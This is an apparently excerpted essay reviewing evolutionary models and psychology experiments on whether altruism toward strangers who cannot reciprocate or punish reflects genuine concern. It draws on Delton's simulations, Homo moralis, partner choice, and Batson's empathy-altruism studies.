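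In one set of runs, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the evidence allowed. Selection acted on how often they cooperated when they believed they were in a single-round game, and this rate began near zero. The examples below have b = 3 and equal numbers of single-round and repeated games.

| Chance that a "single round" belief is wrong | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation despite that belief |
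|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In a repeated game of 10 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating earns 20 and defecting earns 3, a difference of 17. If an agent has a 16% chance of being in such a game and is otherwise in a one-shot game, cooperating brings an expected gain of 2.7 from the repeated game and an expected loss of 0.84 from the one-shot game. Even at 7%, the expected gain is about 1.2, against an expected loss of 0.93.

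In a second set of runs, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection instead acted on how much evidence they needed to conclude that a game was a single round. They evolved to need a lot. With the modest benefits of the earlier examples, they cooperated in about 60% of single-round games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Cooperation also survived when the researchers made agents defect by accident one time in 20 and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy that never forgives. Delton and colleagues expect the same logic to apply to secrecy, since people who think nobody is watching are sometimes wrong.

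Zefferman reran the simulation with other strategies. When he replaced permanent defection with a strategy that defects once and then cooperates, one-shot cooperation became less common. He then let some agents play tit-for-two-tats and added an alternative to tit-for-tat that defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and keeps cooperating only if its partner does too. With these strategies, one-shot cooperation virtually disappeared. Agents evolved to defect on a first meeting even when there was strong evidence that they would meet again, because a forgiving partner let them make up for it.

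Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that this is what their model predicts. If defecting is the best way to open a long relationship, an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked only what uncertainty adds to it.

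That answer is right about the logic, but it makes generosity to strangers depend on a local convention of cooperating from the first meeting. Zefferman concludes that people would do better to learn their group's norms than to inherit a fixed habit of cooperating. *Super-additive cooperation* reports that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when people can choose how much to give. So the simulation describes one way generosity could have evolved, but gives little reason to think it had to.

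### Concern or caution

Delton and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that selection may have given people motives to be generous even when they see no possible gain, and that generosity may be "a bedrock feature of human nature". Their simulation is compatible with this but does not include such motives. A probability evolves in one set of runs and a threshold in the other, and nothing in an agent represents how its partner is doing. Distinguishing Ames from Cole would require partners with different needs, but every partner in the simulation gains the same b from help.

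Zimmermann and Efferson found that, in models of this kind, selection favours exactly the behaviour that an unbiased, rational agent would choose. On their analysis, cooperating with apparent strangers is a good bet, and Burke would make it too if he knew the odds.

In the second set of runs, the figures of 60% and 1% imply that agents stop cooperating once the chance that they are in a repeated game falls below roughly 8%. This rule is cautious and leaves a wide margin for error. Agents in the first set of runs came closer to ignoring the evidence. An agent that cooperated 96% of the time did so whether its belief was barely justified or almost certain, because the researchers had given it a single probability for all such cases.

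An agent with either disposition would still be generous on its first night in the dark, and perhaps for the rest of its life if it never received strong enough evidence that nobody would respond. But if its descendants could always tell when a partner would never be able to repay or retaliate, each act of help to such a partner would reduce their fitness by 1 and bring nothing back. In the simulation, where every agent starts with a fitness of 10, that is a loss of up to a tenth per generation, and selection would quickly remove the habit.

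## Selection acting on preferences

In what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, agents inherit preferences and choose how to act on them, unlike agents that follow a rule such as tit-for-tat, which need not want anything. Preferences guide the agents' choices, and those choices determine everyone's material payoffs. Agents with higher material payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their preferences, so selection acts on preferences through the behavior they produce.

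Selection on preferences bears directly on motive, because what evolves is what the agent values. An agent that puts a positive weight (α) on others' payoffs has terminal concern, since it gives up some of its own payoff because it values theirs, without expecting anything back. It can still end up with a higher payoff than an agent that cares only about its own, if others know what it cares about.

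### A conscience that others can see

In a 1987 paper, the economist Robert Frank asked whether *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested agent of economic theory, would want a conscience if he could choose his own preferences. Frank argued that some gains are open only to people whom others trust when nobody can check on them. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is safe to trust, and if the feeling shows in ways that are hard to fake, such as blushing, others will seek that person out. People who have the feeling therefore gain an advantage, but they can't acquire the feeling by deciding that it would be useful.

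In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) count Frank among the pioneers of this field. They trace the underlying idea to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that being committed to a course of action can be an advantage. They also single out a 1992 paper in which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari showed that reciprocity could be evolutionarily stable in a simple game whose players knew each other's preferences. Preferences are evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with different preferences earn less than the residents.

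Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later showed that trustworthiness can be stable too if others can observe it. Suppose a villager can lend a neighbour a boat for the season. Without the loan, each earns 2. If the borrower shares the catch, each earns 4, and if he keeps it all, he earns 6 and the lender nothing. A borrower whose guilt would feel as bad as losing 3 prefers to share, because 4 is more than 6 − 3.

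If lenders can see who has a conscience, they lend only to borrowers who have one. Those borrowers earn 4 fish, while borrowers without a conscience earn 2. If lenders can't see it, they lend to everyone as long as more than half of borrowers have a conscience, and borrowers without one earn 6 fish while those with one earn 4. The share of borrowers with a conscience then falls until lending stops. In both cases selection depends only on how many fish a borrower earns, because guilt affects what he chooses but doesn't reduce the fish he gets from that choice.

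### A middling weight on others

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, let α, the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff, evolve. Agents meet once to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each values an outcome at (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff, and each can see the other's α. They play a Nash equilibrium under these valuations, so neither could get an outcome it values more by changing only its own choice.

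Against a partner who cooperates, an agent gets R by cooperating. By defecting it gets T and leaves the partner with S, which it values at (1 − α)T + αS. It therefore cooperates when α is above

α_C = (T − R)/(T − S).

Against a partner who defects, it gets P by defecting too. By cooperating it gets S and gives the partner T, which it values at (1 − α)S + αT. It therefore defects when α is below

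α_D = (P − S)/(T − S).

With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are α_C = 0.1 and α_D = 0.2. An agent with α = 0 always defects, and one with α = 0.4 always cooperates. An agent with α = 0.15 is between the thresholds, so it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. The table gives each agent's behavior and average material payoff.

| | Partner has α = 0 | Partner has α = 0.15 | Partner has α = 0.4 |
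|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 0** | Defects, gets 1 | Defects, gets 1 | Defects, gets 5 |
| **α = 0.15** | Defects, gets 1 | Cooperates half the time, gets 2.6 | Cooperates, gets 4.5 |
| **α = 0.4** | Cooperates, gets 0 | Cooperates, gets 4.5 | Cooperates, gets 4.5 |

The middling agent avoids the main weakness of each extreme. The selfish agent exploits generous partners but earns only 1 with everyone else. The generous agent earns 4.5 with anyone who cares at all, but nothing with the selfish. The middling agent also earns 4.5 with the generous, and the selfish can't exploit it. In a selfish population, a few middling agents earn 1 in most encounters, like everyone else, but 2.6 when they meet one another, so they spread.

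But middling agents don't take over for good. When two of them meet, they could settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Salahshour and Couzin assume that they randomize in the proportions that make each indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which is half and half with these numbers, so they often fail to cooperate with each other. Generous agents avoid these failures, so they earn more than middling agents once selfish agents are rare. As generous agents spread, selfish agents can return, because they earn more than middling agents when the generous outnumber the middling by more than 3.25 to 1. As the selfish multiply, the generous lose most, and middling agents recover. With only these three values of α, all three types would earn the same, about 3.1, in a population that was 31% selfish, 16% middling and 53% generous.

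Salahshour and Couzin's simulations produced cycles of this kind. They followed 10,000 agents, all starting with α = 0. Offspring inherited their parent's α, except for one in 1,000, which got a random value between 0 and 1. With T, P and S as above, cooperation evolved when R was above 4 but not when it was below. At R = 4 the two thresholds are equal. When R is lower, agents between the thresholds defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, and purely selfish agents drive them out. Placing the agents on a grid, where they met only their neighbours, made little difference.

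The same trait worked in two other games. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck but would prefer that the other did it. Selection settled on agents with just enough concern for others to cooperate with a cooperator, because agents with less concern ended up in more standoffs and selfish drivers exploited those with more. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting together but each is safer alone, unconditional cooperators took over.

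### Terminal motive, conditional conduct

The middling agent cooperates only with partners who cooperate, as a trader would, but for different reasons. It gives its own payoff a weight of 0.85 and its partner's a weight of 0.15. If its partner cooperates, the agent would gain 0.5 by defecting and its partner would lose 4.5. The weighted loss (0.675) exceeds the weighted gain (0.425), so the agent cooperates. If its partner defects, the agent would lose 1 by cooperating and its partner would gain 4. The weighted loss (0.85) exceeds the weighted gain (0.6), so the agent defects. It cares about both partners equally, but cooperating with a cooperator helps the partner more and requires a smaller sacrifice.

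Unlike the soldier who stops caring about a comrade who betrays him, the middling agent never stops caring, and its conduct changes because its concern is weak. It also cooperates without enforcement. The game has one round, so the partner can't retaliate later, but the agent still prefers cooperating with a cooperator to taking the extra 0.5. A larger gain from defecting could change that preference.

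Enforcement now acts through the selection of preferences rather than on individual choices. A partner with α = 0.15 cooperates with an agent whose α is 0.4 and defects against one whose α is 0. This gives concern for others an advantage, but it requires the partner to see the agent's α before acting. Salahshour and Couzin call this assumption crucial and suggest that it can hold in small groups or where people have reputations. They leave uncertainty about others' preferences to future work. The result also assumes that agents can't deceive one another about their preferences, because in this model an agent that cared about nobody else but appeared to have α = 0.4 would do better than any honest type.

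### When visibility rewards spite and aggression

When others can see a person's preferences, they may treat that person differently. Kindness can benefit its owner in this way, and so can other preferences. In 1998, Bester and Güth modeled pairs of people who each choose how much effort to put into a task, x for the first person and y for the second. The first person's material payoff is (b − x)x + cxy, where b sets how much the task is worth to a person working alone and c measures how much one person's effort adds to the value of the other's.

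If b = 10 and c = 0.5, two selfish people each put in 6.67 and earn 44.4. Someone with a weight on others of α = 0.25 puts in 7.27, and a selfish partner who sees this responds with 6.82. The caring person then earns 44.6 and the partner earns 46.5. When caring people are rare, nearly all selfish people meet other selfish people and earn 44.4, slightly less than the caring people do, so caring people can spread. The stable weight on others is c/2, which is 0.25 here.

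When c is negative, each person's effort makes the other's less worthwhile, and the stable weight is negative. Someone who visibly enjoys the other's losses puts in more effort, so the partner puts in less, and that smaller effort does the spiteful person less harm. Alger and Weibull suggest that selection could sustain more altruism among people who depended on hunting big game, which takes teamwork, than among people who gathered scarce roots and berries, where one person's gathering leaves less for others. This would explain why concern evolved in some places and not in others, but they offer no data to test the idea.

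Aggression can be an advantage in the same way. Suppose two people want the same fishing spot. If one insists and the other yields, they get 4 and 0. If both yield, they share it and get 2 each, and if both insist, they fight and get −1 each. Two selfish people who know each other's preferences each insist two-thirds of the time and get 0.67 on average. But anyone who obviously loves insisting gets 4 from every selfish person, whose best response is to yield. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull found in 1995 that selfish people and committed aggressors can coexist. With these payoffs, the mixture is stable when 10 people in 13 are aggressors, and both types then average only about 0.15.

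Selfishness is rarely stable when preferences are visible, but what replaces it depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, visibility tends to favour concern for others, because cooperators can reward that concern.

### When preferences are hidden

If nobody can see how much you care about others (α), your partner's choice can depend only on what people are usually like, so caring about him no longer makes him treat you better. In a large population where people meet at random, someone with a rare new preference also almost never meets anyone who shares it. Alger and Weibull explain that selection favors selfishness under these conditions.

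Suppose everyone has α = 0.15 and expects others to cooperate, so each earns 4.5. A selfish newcomer receives the same cooperation, defects and earns 5. In a selfish population, a newcomer with α = 0.4 cooperates, earns 0 and dies out, while the others earn 1. Selfishness earns more in both cases because, when your preferences can't affect what others do, you earn the most by caring only about your own material payoff.

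Selection need not remove every other preference. In a selfish population, a newcomer with a weak concern for others (α = 0.15) defects like everyone else and earns the same, so selection can't act on that concern. The result is about which behaviour survives, and a population could keep some weak concern for others as long as nobody acted on it.

### "What if everyone did this?"

But people rarely meet entirely at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assume that agents can't see each other's preferences but meet their own type more often than they would by chance. They measure this assortment by σ, which has the same definition as r in Hamilton's rule and equals 1/2 for siblings. Assortment can come from culture as well as genes, for example when children copy their parents' values.

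They allowed almost any preferences to compete, including altruism, spite and a dislike of inequality. The type that came out as stable was one they call *Homo moralis*, which values playing x against a partner who plays y at

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y. The second term is what the agent would get if its partner did the same as it does. Alger and Weibull compare it to Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on a rule that you could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality, and the stable degree is κ = σ.

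To see why, consider a rare mutant that plays y in a population that plays x. With probability σ it meets another mutant, and otherwise it meets a resident. On average it earns

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y),

which is exactly what a *Homo moralis* with κ = σ tries to maximize. If the residents have already chosen the conduct that maximizes this, no mutant can earn more by doing something else.

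In the game with only b and c, such an agent helps when σb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. In Alger and Weibull's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. A *Homo moralis* always defects in this game if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3. Between those values it cooperates some of the time. Siblings with κ = 1/2, for example, would cooperate two-thirds of the time.

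Assortment between strangers can be positive too. Alger and Weibull imagine business students in classes of 100, each with an even chance of going into partnership with a classmate. If a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 members of a class on average, σ is about 0.2. The same person could be quite moral with family, where assortment is high, and selfish in a market, where it is low. If people can recognize one another's groups but not one another's values, the stable degree of morality is positive within the group and zero towards outsiders. Selection between groups also limited goodwill to group members, but here the groups do not compete.

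*Homo moralis* is motivated by something closer to duty than to terminal concern for its partner. Alger and Weibull give an example, which they credit to Ariel Rubinstein, where this works out worse for the partner. Two people need to take a boat out, and one must steer while the other rows. The one who steers gets 2 and the one who rows gets 1, but if both try to do the same job, they get nothing. In one country everybody insists on steering. A visitor who is fully moral in this sense (κ = 1) tosses a coin, because that would be best if everybody did it, and half the time the boat doesn't go out. A selfish visitor rows, because 1 is better than nothing, and an altruist rows too, so the locals would rather meet either of them than the moralist.

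### A counterexample and a repair

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, found a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull first stated it. Two people with σ = 1/2 contribute to a joint project, and extra effort from one can partly make up for less from the other. *Homo moralis* contributes 1.5 and earns 3.75. A mutant that is indifferent between contributing 1.45 and 1.55, and chooses by tossing a coin, earns about 3.7512 when it is rare, a tiny advantage that the theorem rules out.

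Akdeniz and colleagues call this a relatively minor failure and suggest repairing it by excluding mutants with preferences like this one. The preference has two peaks, at 1.45 and 1.55, and the original proof relied on a result that assumes preferences don't have this shape. Alger and Weibull, in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, have since corrected a different gap in the part of a later theorem that covers which other preferences are unstable. Their proof had assumed that certain sets were not empty, and they replaced it with one that uses a stronger condition.

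A more important objection is that mutants can outperform *Homo moralis* when agents can choose at random. Suppose that only the larger of the two contributions counts, so that the best arrangement is for one person to work and the other to rest. *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if both did the same, so it misses the benefit of acting differently. With σ = 1/2 and payoffs of 4 × the larger contribution − the square of one's own, it chooses its contribution uniformly at random between 1 and 2 and earns 4.33 on average. Rare mutants that contribute 0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half earn 4.75 on average, because often one person works while the other rests, even when two mutants meet.

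Ordinary altruists, who value their own payoff plus σ times their partner's (equivalent to α = 1/3 for siblings), do better in the same game. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) accepts the central theorem but argues that it doesn't show that morality beats altruism. The paper considers two ways of extending *Homo moralis* to agents that randomize. With the first, the two types can behave differently, but altruists can invade wherever their behavior differs. With the second, nobody can invade *Homo moralis*, but everything it does in equilibrium is also an equilibrium among altruists, so the difference between the types nearly disappears.

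I find this criticism persuasive. It means that assortment with hidden preferences can favour terminal concern for a partner, not only a concern with rules, and that the weight on the partner depends on the assortment. Either way, the predicted weight on a stranger met at random is zero. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that human morality extends to people with whom relatedness is zero, and that humans are unusually good at working out what others want. They conclude that the evidence that assortment and hidden preferences explain human morality is mixed at best.

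### Choosing partners

People's real preferences are only partly visible to others, who can learn more about them with effort. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Frank argued that this explains why honest and dishonest people coexist.

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that cooperators can tell whether someone is a cooperator if they give up 0.5 to examine him closely. A cooperator who examines people and deals only with other cooperators earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. One who trusts everybody earns 3p − 1, where p is the share of cooperators, so trusting everybody is better when p is above 5/6. But when nobody examines anybody, selfish people earn 1 more than cooperators, and their share grows. When p falls below 5/6, cooperators start examining people again, and selfish people can deal only with one another and earn nothing. The population therefore stays near one selfish person in six. If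 examining someone took only 0.2, the selfish share would be near one in 15.

Under partner choice, selfish people lose out because others leave them for better partners. Reciprocity instead relies on people punishing an earlier offence or withholding favours in return. In 2008, John McNamara and colleagues simulated agents that inherited levels of cooperativeness and choosiness, and left partners who did not cooperate enough to satisfy them. Choosiness and cooperativeness rose together when agents lived long enough to benefit from searching for a better partner, but cooperation stayed low when lives were short.

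Partner choice rewards whatever choosers can observe. In an experiment that Pat Barclay and Robb Willer published in 2007, people competed to be more generous when others could later choose them as partners, and the most generous were chosen more often. People were also more sceptical of generosity when the generous person had more to gain from it. If choosers can see only acts, Burke can give as much as Ames and get the same partners. Partner choice favours Ames over Burke only when choosers can tell why someone gave, or can watch what he does when he thinks it doesn't count.

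It also requires partners to have alternatives. If one man owns every boat on the coast, he will have a crew whether or not he cares about them.

### Cooperating without looking

Choosers can sometimes observe whether a person stops to calculate before helping. If a friend asks for a lift to the hospital and you ask how far it is before agreeing, she learns something about you. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Nowak modelled this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015).

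In each round, an envelope contains the temptation to defect, which is usually small but occasionally large. A man may open the envelope before he decides whether to cooperate. A woman sees whether he opened it and what he did, and then either continues the relationship or leaves. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

- Cooperating brings each of them 1 per round.
- Defecting brings him 2 in nine rounds out of 10 and 30 in the tenth, and she loses 20 when he does it.
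- After each round there is a 90% chance of another if she stays, so permanent cooperation is worth 10 to him on average.

A man who looks will cooperate when the temptation is small, as long as she would stay, but he will defect when it is 30, because that is more than the relationship is worth. She then gains 1 in nine rounds out of ten and loses 20 in the other, an average loss of 1.1 per round. She is better off leaving anyone who looks, even if he cooperates that time. If he knows this, he can either open the envelope and take what is inside, worth 4.8 on average, or never look and get 10, so he doesn't look and she stays.

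Not looking benefits him only because she can observe it. If she couldn't, he would open every envelope, cooperate when it contained 2, and defect when it contained 30. She would expect that and leave. The three authors found that not looking also emerges when players learn or evolve, and they use it to explain why people admire those who act on principle and why friends don't keep track of favours.

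The model shows why it can be advantageous to be someone who doesn't calculate, but several kinds of people fit that description. Ames helps without looking because his friend needs him. Cole helps out of habit. Burke can also leave the envelope closed, since 10 is more than 4.8, but he will open it as soon as no one can see him. Selection would favour Ames and Cole over Burke only if Burke sometimes gave himself away. Ames's concern may also be limited. If α is small, a large enough temptation would change his mind, and he stays reliable partly because he never finds out how large the temptation is.

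### Learning rules and the effort of calculating

Selection can also act on how agents learn. Suppose two people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each adjusts his strategy over time, keeping any change that improves some score. A selfish learner's score is his own payoff. In 2022, Alex McAvoy, Julian Kates-Harbeck, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Christian Hilbe showed through simulation and analysis that selfish learning is unstable in most of the classic two-player repeated games. Two selfish learners often lead each other to outcomes that are bad for both.

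Four researchers compared selfish learners with learners whose score sometimes depends on the two players' combined payoff and sometimes on how equal the payoffs are. The second kind of learner can lead a selfish partner to cooperate, because the learner's adjustments make cooperation the partner's best way to increase its own payoff. When selection acted on long-run payoffs, it favoured learning rules that took the other player into account. The researchers also examined data from an experiment with people and found that selfish learning could not explain how participants behaved when earning more conflicted with fairness.

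A learning rule is different from a desire. A mechanism that responds only to a person's own rewards can produce terminal concern for others, as it did in the soldier, and a learner that uses the pair's total payoff to decide which habits to keep might act on those habits without thinking about the other person. The result makes it more likely that selection produced minds that treat other people's payoffs as feedback, but it leaves open whether those minds also want others to do well. Because the games are repeated, each learner can still respond to what the other does.

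Preferences may also differ in how much effort they take to apply, which most of these models ignore. Schulz argued that wanting someone's welfare directly takes less thought than working out each time what one would gain from it. A rough calculation shows when that would matter. Suppose that helping pays in a share q of encounters, because others can respond, and loses the helper c in the rest. A calculator works out which kind of encounter each one is and helps only when it pays, but the effort uses up k every time. An agent who simply cares helps every time and loses (1 − q)c per encounter that the calculator would have saved. Caring does better when

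k > (1 − q)c.

If others can respond in 95% of encounters and c = 1, caring is better when calculating takes more than 0.05. If they can respond in only half, calculating must take more than 0.5 for caring to be better. Simple concern is therefore most likely to survive as a way of saving effort where others can almost always respond. An agent that nobody could ever punish would not need to calculate, since it could follow the equally simple rule of never helping.

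## Experiments on human motives when nobody can know or punish

Selection could have given people terminal concern for others, a dread of guilt, a desire to follow rules, or a cautious habit of acting as if someone were watching. Researchers can test closely between these possibilities only in humans, because people can understand a promise of secrecy, turn down an invitation and describe what they feel. Psychologists have mostly studied why people help someone they feel sorry for, while economists have mostly studied how much money people give away when nobody can trace the gift.

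### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and people can be wrong about their own. Sacrifice doesn't prove altruism either, since a hero may want admiration, which tends to grow with the risk. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) use an office story to show how a motive can be inferred from behavior. Suzie is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Over lunch she receives two tickets from her father and invites John, which tells Frank that she was interested in the concert.

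When an act serves two goals, the act alone doesn't show which one motivated it. The researcher has to change the situation so that the person can reach one goal without the other, and then see which goal the behaviour follows. Burke, for example, gives fish only for what the village will do in return. If he lands his catch at night, nobody sees it, so he can keep his fish without losing his good name.

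The social psychologist Daniel Batson used this method for decades to study empathy, by which he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. He distinguished it from personal distress, which covers more self-centred feelings such as alarm and anxiety. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's need.

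To create empathy in a laboratory, he often used Ezra Stotland's 1969 technique, in which some participants imagine how a person in trouble feels while others attend to something impersonal, such as the person's movements. People who feel more empathy help more. In a 1990 experiment, participants felt empathy for a young woman over one of two different problems and became more willing to help only with that problem, so empathy had not simply put them in a generous mood.

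Egoism can also explain all of this. Burke might have learned that people judge him most harshly for ignoring those who arouse pity, and Dunn, who cares only about his own comfort, would feel worst about ignoring them. Batson therefore tested the egoistic explanations one at a time.

### A refusal that nobody would know about

Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation in the Empathic Mediation*, proposed that empathy leads people to help partly because others may judge them. If that is the only reason, empathy should make no difference to helping when a refusal is secret.

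Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986. In what they thought was a study of how people form impressions, students read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state, who wrote that she was lonely and hoped to find a friend. The experimenters told half of them to imagine how Janet felt and half to focus objectively on her writing technique. They then unexpectedly invited each student to join a study of long-term relationships, which meant spending time with Janet over the next month.

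Half of the students could refuse in secret. Their notes came in a sealed envelope, and supposedly nobody else would read them. These students filled out the questionnaires anonymously and sent their reply, also sealed, to a professor who had not seen the notes. Janet would hear about the invitation only if the student accepted it. The other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and see their reply, and that Janet would learn of a refusal.

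Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives the average amount of time that students offered:

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal secret** | 1.29 | 2.44 |
| **Refusal known** | 0.67 | 1.71 |

Empathy added 1.15 to the help students offered when refusal was secret and 1.04 when it was not. Both groups offered more time when refusal was secret, though the experiment was too small to give that increase much weight. A student like Burke would have offered Janet less in secret, but the high-empathy students did not. In a companion study in which every refusal was secret, Fultz and colleagues measured empathy by asking students how they felt, and those who felt more of it offered more help.

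The result rules out someone like Burke who believes the sealed envelope keeps his choice secret, but not someone who suspects that professors lie to students, as these professors did. A person who always allows for the chance of discovery would help equally in both conditions, and Delton and colleagues' simulations of reciprocity under uncertainty suggest that selection could have made people cautious in roughly this way. But this doesn't explain why students would become more cautious when they think about Janet's feelings, unless they also believe that others punish them more for ignoring somebody who arouses pity.

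### Permission to leave

The seventeenth-century biographer John Aubrey wrote that Thomas Hobbes was once asked why he had given money to a beggar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Hobbes answered that the money relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it. Relieving one's own distress is Dunn's motive. Making the gift secret can't expose this motive, but giving the donor a way to avoid the beggar can, because he could then relieve his own distress by leaving.

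In 1981 Batson and colleagues had students watch a recording of an actress, believing it was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. After the second trial Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the research assistant wondered whether the observer might take Elaine's place. Some observers knew that they could go home if they refused, while others knew that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the experimenters gave each observer a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, showing values and interests either very like the observer's own or very different.

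| Share who agreed to take the shocks | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Free to leave** | 18% | 91% |
| **Must watch eight more trials** | 64% | 82% |

When the low-empathy observers had to keep watching, most of them volunteered, and when they could leave, most of them left. Most of the high-empathy observers volunteered in both cases. The percentages fit groups of 11 people, with 2 low-empathy and 10 high-empathy volunteers when observers could leave, and 7 and 9 when they had to stay. The difference between 91% and 82% in the high-empathy groups is therefore a single person, but the gap between 2 volunteers and 10 is hard to attribute to chance. The pattern held in further experiments with a different person in need and another way of making escape easy.

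This pattern did not hold in one experiment, published in 1983, where helping meant stronger shocks. Batson and colleagues told observers that if they helped, they would receive shocks at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to help only when they would otherwise have to go on watching.

Batson had expected this collapse in helping, since fear of pain can outweigh concern for others. If the shocks do harm b to Elaine and would do harm c to the observer, an observer who puts weight α on her welfare and 1 − α on their own should take her place when αb > (1 − α)c, or α > c/(b + c). If the shocks hurt Elaine three times as much as they would hurt the observer, any α above 1/4 is enough. If they would hurt both equally, α has to exceed 1/2. Very few people value a stranger that highly, so helping should collapse even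 if people have a modest terminal concern for others.

Egoism also predicts this result. Perhaps the high-empathy observers had both selfish and altruistic motives, which were strong enough only in combination to make them accept a painful shock. The experiment can't distinguish that from a single, purely selfish motive.

### Escape from a memory

Leaving the room doesn't help someone who expects to lie awake thinking about Elaine. Few people believe they would stop worrying about their mother if they left her in grave distress. High-empathy observers might have volunteered because they thought only helping would give them peace of mind, in which case Dunn would also volunteer when free to leave. *Moral Psychology* concluded from this objection that the question was still unresolved.

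In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tested the explanation that people help to end their own distress by varying how easy participants thought it would be to forget the person in need. People who felt empathy helped more even when they expected forgetting to be comparatively easy. That condition is close to offering Dunn the pill that abolishes guilt, and most people who felt empathy helped anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later entry on altruism counts the finding, together with Batson's, as a major advance against that explanation.

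Another rival explanation is that people help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this. In one, some participants would hear how the woman they had helped was doing, and others would not. Someone who helps for the pleasure of hearing good news has no reason to help if no news will come. In the other two, participants learned how likely it was that a person in need had improved, then chose whether to receive an update on her. People who want vicarious joy should avoid updates that are likely to be bad. None of the three experiments produced the pattern this motive predicts.

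Batson and his colleagues also ran tests of guilt and shame. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that the hypothesis had repeatedly survived challenges from egoistic alternatives, but went on to attack the whole programme.

### What later studies confirmed

Most of these experiments had few participants, and many well-known findings in psychology have since failed to replicate in larger studies by other researchers. In 2018 William McAuliffe and colleagues published an online study with 680 participants. They had preregistered it, committing to their predictions and analysis beforehand. They described their results as "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathy and helping.

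Batson and the egoists agree that people who feel empathy help more, and disagree about their motive. A large sample makes it much less likely that this link is due to chance, but it does not show that these people would still help if they could refuse in secret or escape easily. The evidence for those two claims still comes mainly from the older experiments and their variants.

In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020) pooled studies that compared instructing people to imagine someone's feelings, instructing them to stay objective, and giving no instruction. Staying objective reduced empathic concern, but imagining did not significantly increase it, contrary to what experimenters had assumed. So the "high-empathy" students who read Janet's notes probably felt about what anyone would feel on reading them, and the "low-empathy" students had suppressed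 it. This supports the generality of the findings, since concern seems to be the ordinary reaction to a vivid case of need. But people can also turn this concern off fairly easily by attending to something else, and someone who would rather not help may do so.

### Whether helper and helped have merged

Cialdini and colleagues argued that taking another person's perspective makes people feel one with that person, and that this sense of oneness, rather than the empathy that accompanies it, causes them to help. Melvin Lerner had expressed the suspicion more bluntly in 1980, writing that we overflow with kindness "for our own sweet, innocent selves". If a helper no longer distinguishes herself from the person she helps, the question of whether she helps for that person's sake has no clear meaning.

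Cialdini and colleagues measured oneness by asking participants to choose among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how much they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. In three studies, oneness rather than empathy predicted helping.

Philosophers reply that these measures don't capture the kind of identity that matters. A woman of 30 who saves for when she is 70 is being prudent, because the older woman will be her, however little they resemble each other. Identical twins are still two people. An altruist may think that she and Elaine are very similar, or belong together, and choose heavily overlapping circles without believing that the shocks are going into her own arm. If she did believe that, Joshua May remarks, the natural conclusion would be that she was delusional.

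That rules out the egoistic reading, but not the causal claim that something other than empathy produces the help. Batson and colleagues replied in the same year, pointing to problems in the methods of the three studies. They also ran two experiments that avoided these problems, and in these empathy clearly played a role. If oneness does matter, a person might still care terminally about those she feels one with, but she would be less likely to help anybody she regards as a different sort of creature.

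### Whether God was watching

Many people believe in an all-knowing God who rewards and punishes conduct. A sealed envelope would not hide their choice from God, so a believer could have helped Janet in secret for Burke's reason, with God as the enforcer. To explain why empathy mattered, the egoist has to add that people expect God to be angrier when they ignore someone they pity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a serious possibility that researchers have not systematically explored.

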